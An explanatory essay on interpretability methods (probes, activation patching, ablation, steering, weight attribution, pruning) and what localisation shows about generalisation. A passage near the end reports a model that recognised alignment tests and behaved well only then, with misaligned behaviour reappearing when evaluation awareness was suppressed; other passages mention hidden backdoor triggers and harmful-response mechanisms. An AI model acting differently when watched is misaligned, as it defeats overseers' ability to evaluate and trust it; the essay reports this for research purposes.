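# Locating Neural Network Behaviours in Weights and in Activations, and What a Location Shows About Generalisation

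## Weights, activations and the ways of locating a behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and the trained network applies the same weights to every input. Running the network on an input produces activations, the intermediate results of the computation, which vary with the input. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", both the weights and the activations contribute to the answer. Localisation is the search for the weights or activations that cause such a behaviour.

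Locating a behaviour is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks. Researchers who know which part of a network produces a behaviour can try to remove or monitor it. They also hope to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal might come from an internal representation of toxicity, or from something that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. The two may be impossible to tell apart on familiar prompts, but a refusal based on toxicity is much more likely to carry over safely to new ones.

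### From weights to activations in one layer

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector passes up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a layer that receives the vectors $h$ computes

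$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'),$$

if one leaves out a rescaling step known as layer normalisation.

The attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads, each with four weight matrices. Three of these turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can look back to, converts the similarities into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. The fourth matrix writes the result into the residual stream. At the last word of "The Colosseum is in", a head might fetch information from the position of "Colosseum". The proportions are often called "attention weights", but they are activations, because the head computes them afresh for every input.

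The second block, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry in the list of numbers between the two matrices is a neuron. If a neuron has two incoming weights, 2 and −1, and no bias term, the incoming vector (3, 1) gives it an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. With the same weights, the vector (1, 3) gives a sum of −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

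Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Because these outputs are added, researchers can ask what a single head or MLP contributes.

### What the responsible part can be

The smallest possible location for a behaviour is a single weight, which is one number in one matrix. A neuron is a single activation, though it comes with the weights that feed it and the weights that carry its output onward. An attention head involves both, since its matrices are weights and its output is an activation. A whole layer is easy to find and intervene on, but locating a behaviour there doesn't separate it from everything else the layer does.

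Many recent studies look instead for a direction. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted combination of the $d$ numbers. Directions became popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while some combinations of neurons track one recognisable concept. Directions are harder to search for than neurons. Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher can test a layer's neurons one by one, but there are infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one takes an extra tool such as a trained classifier. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which switches refusal on and off may be only one of several internal representations of refusal.

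The counterpart among the weights is a low-rank piece of a matrix. The simplest has the form $u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors. It outputs $u$ scaled by how far the incoming activation extends along $v$. Every matrix is a sum of these simplest pieces, and a low-rank piece is a sum of a few of them. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide a whole network's weights into simple components of roughly this kind. When several heads, neurons or directions work together, researchers call those components and the connections between them a circuit.

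Researchers differ on whether to search weights or activations. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, prefer weights because an activation depends on both the input and many parameters. That is a fair point, but the effect of changing a weight also depends on the input. In the small neuron above, setting the weight of 2 to zero cuts the activation from 5 to 0 on the input (3, 1) but does not change it on the input (1, 3).

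### Probes, and the gap between decodable and used

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the text from the network's activations. The researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the network on each, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits $W$ and $b$ so that $Wh + b$ predicts the label. This gives an accuracy on held-out texts and, for a linear probe with two classes, a direction in activation space. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the example of a model that translates between English and French. Nobody can tell by inspection whether the values in its first hidden layer carry information about the language of the input, but they do if a probe can learn to use them to separate English inputs from French ones.

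Probes need controls because a flexible enough classifier can compute the property itself or fit noise. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed that researchers also train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the true labels. If a probe scores 90% on the true labels and 85% on random ones, only the five-point difference counts as evidence about the activations.

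Probing measures whether information is available in a representation (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the model causally uses that information. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports a common belief that a linear probe reveals features the original model uses.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe's success in decoding a property shows that the model uses that property for its task. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. From a large public dataset they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left nearly 70,000 for training. Because tense never varied, knowing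 it could not help with the task. They trained sentence encoders on these pairs, froze them, and fitted a probe for tense on other sentences, in which tense did vary. With one encoder the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 82.9% with the same type of encoder trained on an equally large sample of the original data, in which tense varied.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialise the encoders. With random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task. A further experiment used artificial strings of letters, with the letter c inserted at random into half of them. The right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter, but a probe could detect the c well above chance.

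These encoders were older and smaller than today's transformers, so the percentages do not carry over. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a probe can reach high accuracy on a property that does not help the network with its task. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, while Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that a property is absent, because the probe may have been too weak to find it.

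To test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher can delete the direction the probe found. If $w$ is that direction, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ with $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$, which removes the component along $w$, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the network uses the information, provided that the deletion removed nothing else. If the behaviour stays the same, that is only weak evidence against use, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

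### Intervening on activations

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on a different prompt, and measures the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, describes an experiment with three runs. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the stored one from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

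To measure the shift, researchers often take the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris" in each run. If the difference is 4 in the normal Colosseum run and −1 in the patched run, the effect of the patch is 5. Repeating the procedure over all layers and positions gives a map of effects, with large values at a few places if the experiment has gone well.

The map depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate its handling of the landmark. Patching misses components that treat both prompts alike. For example, a pair about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will reveal whatever distinguishes the two politicians, but not a component that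 ensures the answer is a country. Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, as in the original form of causal tracing, a patching method for factual recall. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that changing the output measure or the way the prompt is corrupted could change the interpretability results.

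Ablation is cruder than patching and needs only one prompt. The researcher sets the chosen activations to zero, or to their average over a dataset, and observes which behaviours fail. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods destroy all the information in the chosen activations. For the Colosseum prompt, this includes the facts that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and the loss of any of these might cause a drop in performance. Ablation also tends to push the network further from its normal states than patching does.

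Steering adds a vector to a model's activations instead of removing something from them. Researchers usually compute the vector $v$ from two sets of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and similar requests that it grants, by subtracting the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. While the model runs on a new prompt, they replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and check whether refusals become more or less frequent. A change shows that activations along $v$ can influence the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way, since a large $\alpha$ may act through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

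### Scoring weights and removing them

Weights stay the same across prompts, so researchers can't patch them from one prompt to another, but they can measure the effect of removing a weight. The standard shortcut for this comes from research on making networks smaller. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) multiplies each weight $w$ by a switch $c$, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is removed. The exact effect of removal is the difference in loss between the two settings, where the loss measures how badly the network does on some chosen data. Computing that difference for each weight would take millions of runs, so *SNIP* instead uses the slope of the loss with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$, which equals the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. One forward and one backward pass gives this product for all the weights.

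Lee and colleagues took the absolute value, because they wanted to keep any connection with a large influence in either direction, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later turned the same criterion to extracting circuits from image networks. To locate a behaviour, the sign is useful too. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, keep it and define the score as

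$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad L(0) - L(w) \approx -I(w).$$

The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular response, so it is low when the response is likely. $L(0)$ is the loss after setting the weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.04 has a score of 0.5 × (−0.04) = −0.02. Setting the weight to zero should therefore raise the loss by about 0.02, which multiplies the probability of the response by roughly 0.98, so the weight supports the response. If the gradient were +0.04, the score would be +0.02 and the weight would make the response less likely. A weight's size alone is a poor guide to its effect. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.001 scores only −0.002, a tenth of the score for the weight of 0.5.

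The estimate extrapolates linearly from the slope at the weight's current value, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as setting the weight to zero. If the gradient rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the weight, the curvature adds ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125, and the loss rises by about 0.0325 instead of 0.02. Classic methods for pruning trained networks relied on curvature because, as *Prospect Pruning* (2022) explains, the first-order term is negligible once a network has converged. This problem is less serious when the loss measures one selected kind of response, because training may not have minimised that loss. Each score also treats its weight in isolation. If either of two weights is enough to produce a response, both may score near zero, even though removing both would eliminate the response.

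A score is therefore a prediction, which researchers test by pruning. They set the selected weights to zero and run the altered network on new prompts. Orgad and colleagues, who applied the method to harmful answers, rank the weights on examples of the target behaviour and again on general tasks, then remove those that rank high only on the first list. Without the second list, pruning might suppress a behaviour merely by damaging the model's language ability. A practical advantage of pruning over patching is that researchers do not have to choose token positions or replacement activations, and the change applies to every later input.

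Gradients can also approximate the result of patching an activation. The estimate is the gradient with respect to that activation multiplied by the difference between its values on two prompts. As before, this method covers all components at once but ignores curvature.

### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. Panigrahi and colleagues tried to find a behaviour by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and looking for the largest changes. This seemingly easy method worked badly, because the most-changed weights were neither few nor closely tied to the task.

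Their alternative, grafting, inserts fine-tuned values at a small set of positions in the original model and leaves the other values unchanged. An optimisation procedure selects the positions so that the hybrid does well on the task. In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, grafts of at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance on the tasks with larger training sets. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, the graft scored 92.4%, against 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. On a harder task with pairs of sentences, the score fell from 88.0% with full fine-tuning to 84.7% with the graft.

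This result held for models that had learned by plain stochastic gradient descent. When the researchers fine-tuned with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, good small grafts existed only if they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Whether a skill sits in a small set of weights can thus depend on how the network learned it, and a failure to find such a set may be due more to the training procedure than to the skill.

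### Necessity, sufficiency and the other tests

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. If ablating an attention head stops a model from answering "Rome", the head is necessary for that answer. A part is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that part remains intact. Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B are both active. Corrupting A breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back. Suppose instead that C responds to either A or B. Restoring A is then sufficient, but corrupting A has no effect because B still activates C. Real networks contain circuits of the second kind. Some attention heads become active only when the usual ones fail, and one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite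 found that these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Whether a set of weights is sufficient for a behaviour also depends on the values of the other weights. The grafts found by Panigrahi and colleagues are sufficient when the rest of the network keeps its original pretrained weights. The same researchers could not find a region that worked without retraining when all other weights were set to zero, even when the region covered 90% of the parameters. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights they prune are necessary, because the model collapses when those weights are kept and the others are set to zero.

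Faithfulness measures the degree to which a circuit is sufficient, that is, how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when run without the rest of the network. If the full model scores "Rome" 4 points above "Paris" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the circuit recovers three quarters of the preference. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

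Researchers measure all of these quantities on particular inputs. A distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones to which they later apply the finding. For example, they might fit a probe for tense on newspaper sentences and then use it on chat messages full of slang and missing verbs. The probe may still work, but its accuracy on newspaper sentences does not guarantee that. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching likewise supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts used in the experiment.

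In the relearning test, a researcher takes a network from which a behaviour has been removed, trains it briefly on a few examples of that behaviour, and measures how fast the behaviour returns. For example, pruning might stop a model from naming capital cities. If training on ten European examples also brings back the capitals of Asia, the model must have kept the knowledge and lost only the means of expressing it, because the examples contained nothing about Asia. Orgad and colleagues ran a test of this type by fine-tuning their pruned models on a few harmful requests and answers. This largely restored the models' ability to produce such answers, and the researchers conclude that pruning had disrupted the generation of harmful text without erasing the knowledge behind it.

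## What a location can and cannot say about untested inputs

Researchers find a location using one set of prompts and usually want to draw conclusions about others. They often say that the finding generalises, which can mean at least five different things. Suppose a team uses 200 harmful requests, all direct questions in English, to find a direction in a chat model's activations. When the team deletes the direction, the model stops refusing these requests. What else can the team conclude?

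### Five claims and the evidence each needs

The narrowest claim is that the deletion also works on other direct English requests. To support it, the team needs to test the deletion on a sample of such requests that it did not use to choose the direction or the layer. It should also delete a random direction for comparison, since an edit that damages the model enough might stop refusals whatever its target. Even this claim can fail. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, mentions edits to language models that revert on paraphrases.

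The team might go further and claim that the deletion works in other domains or formats, such as requests in Swahili or requests buried in a long piece of code. They would need to show that deleting the same direction works in at least one domain they left out of the search. Strictly, that result would support the claim only for that domain. To support a claim about domains in general, they would need to show that the deletion works in several domains that differ from each other and from the original.

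Rare inputs are a harder case because random testing reveals little about them. If a model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent tests all miss the problem is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 tests, that is about 90%. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, they rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% (at the usual 95% level), so the model could still fail on 3,000 of a million similar requests. Even this bound applies only if the later requests resemble the tests. Useful evidence therefore requires at least a test built to contain the rare condition, which somebody must first guess, or an argument from the weights that covers every input in a stated range.

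The team may also expect the direction to keep working after developers train the model further. To check this, they would need to at least repeat the deletion at the same place in the later version. Tests on the earlier version, however many, can't replace this because the weights have changed and locations can move quickly. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, found that the weight directions most relevant to a task shifted substantially within 100 training steps.

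Finally, a neuron's position in one network does not identify a counterpart in a separately trained one, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's function unchanged. Directions have the same problem. The search procedure or the kind of mechanism it finds can carry over, and the minimum test of this is to run the procedure on a second, separately trained model and intervene on the result. A test on a fine-tuned copy of the first model would be much easier to pass, because the copy inherits most of the first model's weights.

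Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a direction could still work after another month of training but fail on Swahili inputs.

### The case for weights

Weights are the same for every input, so they seem to be better evidence than activations about untested inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that a network's parameters implement its mechanisms, while activations only interact with them. A pattern in the activations may come from the data rather than the network.

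*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, illustrates the problem by describing a network that computes a function of two numbers. In all the available data, the two numbers lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as independent. A researcher studying the activations would find the curve and might think it was part of the computation, when it is only a property of the data.

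The opposite danger is that something important stays hidden, as in the essay's example of a small network that approximates $x^2$. The network has ten hidden neurons, and its outgoing weights combine their activations into one number. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output, and a researcher can find it from the outgoing weights but not from the activations alone. Looking at the weights is simple in this network, but the useful directions are much harder to find in a large layer that computes thousands of such functions at once.

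Some empirical support also comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that many researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. According to the essay, the dictionary depends heavily on the dataset used to train the autoencoder. This counts against treating the dictionary as a description of the model, whose weights did not change between datasets.

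The essay proposes taking account of how the network uses its activations, either by including information from more layers or by decomposing the weights directly. It acknowledges that the second option has a drawback, since there are far more weights than activations. When a reader objected that the examples did not prove activation-based work hopeless, a reply in the discussion of the essay conceded that the argument was not conclusive.

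### A unit that never fires in the tests

The strongest reason to look at weights is that part of a network may be inactive on every test input. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 5).$$

Suppose all test inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then $x_2 - 5$ is always between −5 and −4, so ReLU turns it into zero and the second unit never fires.

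If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently, a probe on the two hidden units cannot recover $x_2$, because the second unit is zero every time. Patching that unit replaces zero with zero, and ablating it, either to zero or to its average, also changes nothing.

The weight attribution score fails too. Let $w$ be the outgoing weight of 10. The derivative of the output with respect to $w$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 5)$, which is zero on every test input, so the score $w \cdot \partial L/\partial w$ is 10 × 0 = 0 for any loss that depends on the output. The incoming weight and the threshold also score zero, since ReLU is flat below the threshold. Better approximations would not help, because setting $w$ to zero has no effect on the test inputs.

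A researcher with only these results would reasonably conclude that $y = 2x_1$. At (1, 1) this rule is correct, because the output is 2 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 2. At (1, 6) the rule still gives 2, but the network gives 2 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 12. Anyone who reads the weights can see the threshold of 5 and the steep increase above it without running the network.

One kind of activation experiment does show that the second unit could matter. If the researcher forces the unit to 1, the output rises by 10. But the experiment doesn't show which inputs would activate the unit, or whether any would.

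In this example, reading the weights works, but scoring them on test inputs fails just as patching does, so the example does not show that weights are better than activations in general. The pruning method of Orgad and colleagues and the grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues have the same limitation, because both select weights by their effect on chosen data. Fine-tuned language models can respond to hidden triggers that ordinary test prompts never include, and a score computed from those prompts would not single out the weights responsible.

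Reading the weights also doesn't show whether $x_2$ ever exceeds 5. It can't if $x_2$ is a proportion, but it often will if $x_2$ is the number of people in a room. A reader commenting on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* similarly argues that identical weights might be safe on one distribution of problems and unsafe on another, so somebody has to describe the problems as well as the network. In a deep network, it is harder to tell whether any text pushes $x_2$ above 5, because $x_2$ would be the output of earlier layers. A researcher would have to work backwards through all of them, with thresholds that depend on thousands of weights at a time.

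### When a weight edit and an activation edit are the same

Some interventions have the same effect whether researchers apply them to weights or to activations. Take a layer that computes $h = Wx$, and let $r$ be a direction of length 1 that the researcher wants to remove from its output. Replacing $W$ by $(I - rr^\top)W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives

$$(I - rr^\top)Wx = Wx - r\,(r^\top Wx) = h - (r^\top h)\,r.$$

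The right-hand side is the formula researchers use to delete a probe's direction from an activation, here with a direction of length 1. For example, if $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's output is (5, 0), the component along $r$ is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to $r$.

This holds for every $x$, including inputs very different from those tested. If the layer has a bias term, the researcher must apply the same projection to it. In a transformer, other blocks also write into the residual stream, so removing $r$ from the stream altogether requires editing the token vectors and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream.

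Steering also has an exact counterpart in the parameters, because adding a fixed vector $\alpha v$ to the output of a layer that computes $Wx + b$ is the same as changing the bias from $b$ to $b + \alpha v$.

In both cases the two versions are the same function, so the weight version cannot generalise better. The algebra guarantees that the direction disappears on every input, but the model could still refuse Swahili requests if it carries the relevant information along another direction in that language, or if $r$ carries something quite different there. The team still needs to test Swahili prompts to find out.

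### Small weight changes and steering vectors

For weight changes in general, the link is only approximate. Write $h(x;\theta)$ for the activations at some layer when the network has weights $\theta$ and receives the input $x$. For a small change $\delta\theta$,

$$h(x;\theta+\delta\theta) - h(x;\theta) \approx D_\theta h(x;\theta)\,\delta\theta,$$

where $D_\theta h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. The input appears on the right-hand side, so the same weight change can shift the activations differently for each input.

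A single multiplication shows why. If $h = wx$, raising $w$ by 0.1 raises $h$ by 0.1 when $x = 1$, by 0.3 when $x = 3$, and not at all when $x = 0$. A steering vector would add the same amount in all three cases. Averaging the shift over examples converts the weight change into a steering vector, but the average may suit few of them. If half the examples have $x = 1$ and half have $x = 3$, the average shift is 0.2, which is twice the correct value for the first group and two thirds of it for the second.

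Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested how closely the effect of a weight update matches a steering vector in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They took one gradient step on statements in a true/false format and recorded the average change in activations at each layer. They also built an ordinary steering vector from sets of true and false statements. The cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, peaked at about 0.58 in layers 19 and 20. Adding the average change to the original model's activations improved its accuracy on held-out examples by up to 10 percentage points.

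A cosine of 0.58 corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, so the vectors are clearly related but not interchangeable. The alignment collapsed at ten times the learning rate, presumably because the linear approximation no longer held for steps that large. These results come from one model on one task.

A broader experiment gave mixed results. The researchers searched for random weight changes that improved performance on a task, turned each into a steering vector, and compared it with a random vector of the same length. The derived vectors did better than the random ones in 9 of 14 combinations of model and task. In one combination, with OLMo-7B, a gain of 1.2 points on the target task came with an average loss of 17 points on the others. A weight edit that looks harmless on average may therefore be a poor guide to how its steering version affects other tasks.

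### Association, intervention and counterfactual

So far this section has considered which inputs a finding covers. Joshi and colleagues also ask what kind of finding it is. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of claims, in which evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the level above. Their running example is refusal.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
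|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change the refusal rate? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) |
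| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have led to a refusal? | The change would have worked in this one run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Association compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$, where $h$ is an activation and $y$ records whether the model refuses. Intervention compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$, where $do$ means that the researcher sets the activation to $\tilde h$ instead of waiting for it to occur. The difference matters if an earlier layer represents a concept that affects both $h$ and refusal. In that case, $h$ predicts refusal well, but changing $h$ may not affect refusal.

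The highest level, counterfactual claims, is the most debatable for neural networks. Joshi and colleagues regard these claims as largely unverifiable without further assumptions. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A researcher can run the same prompt through a network with and without an ablation, keeping everything else fixed, but has to specify what "everything else" includes. If a backup attention head becomes active after the ablation, the researcher can hold it at its old value or let it respond, and the two choices can give different answers. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open research question when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

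The level of causal evidence is separate from the number of inputs it covers. A counterfactual result is the strongest kind of causal evidence but concerns a single run, while an association may hold over millions of prompts.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. About half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supported. For instance, some papers referred to "the circuit" for a task on the basis of patching results, and others extended findings from one distribution of prompts to prompts in general. The estimate depends on how Joshi and colleagues assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of claim. They attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, so one can't infer that half of the results are wrong.

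### Identifiability

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to first state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For a probe, this might be how accurately a concept can be read from a layer. For steering, it might be how much adding a vector of a given strength changes the refusal rate. The estimand is identifiable if only one value fits the available evidence. Otherwise, the explanations that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class.

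The two-unit network shows the difference. For inputs between 0 and 1, every function of the form

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 5)$$

gives the same outputs, whatever the value of $c$. The 2 is identifiable from such tests and $c$ is not. A million more tests in the same range would make no difference, but a single test at (1, 6) would settle the matter, because there the output is $2 + c$.

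What researchers can identify depends on the interactions they try. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if positive sentiment and a certain topic always occur together in researchers' prompts, no analysis of those prompts can establish which of the two a direction represents. The researchers need prompts in which one varies without the other.

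Unsupervised methods are especially prone to this problem. An autoencoder has an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$, and training minimises the reconstruction error $\|a - d(e(a))\|^2$ for activations $a$. If $g$ is any invertible transformation, replacing $e$ by $g \circ e$ and $d$ by $d \circ g^{-1}$ leaves the error unchanged, since $g^{-1}$ undoes $g$. But $g$ can mix the coordinates completely, so that a coordinate that tracked speech now tracks a blend of speech and music. A sparsity penalty excludes many of these alternatives, though several sparse solutions may still score about equally well.

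Good scores on human-readable descriptions also don't show how a network will behave on untested inputs. As the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates, such metrics failed to separate trained networks from random ones. A score that is about as high for a random network can't be evidence about what training produced.

Interventions rule out some explanations but sometimes leave more than one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching a subspace, a space spanned by a few directions, can change behaviour as intended and still mislead researchers about the mechanism. For some tasks, more than one circuit reproduces the behaviour. These circuits explain behaviour on the tested prompts equally well but may differ on other prompts.

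### Carrying an effect from one setting to another

Transportability is the corresponding concept for a change of setting. It concerns when a causal effect measured in one population or environment holds in another, and Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed its formal theory. The simplest case requires only weighting the effect in each group by that group's share of the new setting. Suppose a steering vector raises the refusal rate by 40 points on short prompts and by 10 points on long ones. If 90% of the test prompts are short, the average effect is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37 points. If only 20% of users' prompts are short, the expected effect in use is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 points.

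The calculation assumes that length is the only relevant difference between the tests and real use, and that the tests included both kinds of prompt. If users also send images and the tests had none, there is no image result to reweight. The two-unit network has the same problem, because no test had $x_2$ above 5. Joshi and colleagues see failures of model editing as the predictable result of unexamined assumptions like these. They leave to future research whether transportability criteria can predict, before an edit, which prompts it will work on.

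### Judging a method by whether it works

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gives up the goal of reverse-engineering networks completely and proposes to judge methods by proxy tasks. These are objective tasks chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. On this view, a steering vector that succeeds at its task doesn't have to be the unique representation of anything.

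The main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

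This case favours the pragmatists because the conclusion required so little generalisation. A few bad answers are enough to refute the claim that a model never gives any, provided the steering did not cause them. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the model might have been safe or the vector might have failed to suppress its recognition of tests.

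The DeepMind team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but in tests on proxy tasks they mostly did not. The team had spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, and thinks it would have learned faster by measuring performance on such tasks instead of reconstruction error and sparsity.

Joshi and colleagues interpret the same failure differently. They think the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new data, and that an analysis of identifiability would have made the failure predictable. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the pragmatic approach, similarly warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy,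 the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it represents.

The pragmatists have the better record so far. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their framework by using it to predict failures. For prompts that resemble everyday ones, direct testing takes less work than proving identifiability and is probably more convincing. But success in use does not show what will happen under conditions that have not yet arisen. A company could run the two-unit network for years on inputs between 0 and 1, find that the rule $y = 2x_1$ predicted every output, and still have no evidence about the output at (1, 6).

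## Factual recall: tracing and editing point to different layers

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" because training stored that fact somewhere in its weights. Researchers have looked for where such facts are stored by intervening on activations, and have tested the locations by editing the weights there. When researchers compared the two methods one fact at a time, the results did not agree, although they had seemed to at first.

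### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. After a normal run, the researchers add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and will probably get the answer wrong. They then repeat the noisy run, but restore the activation at one token and one layer to its value from the normal run. The effect of that activation is

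$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy run. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.6, the effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of the probability lost to the noise.

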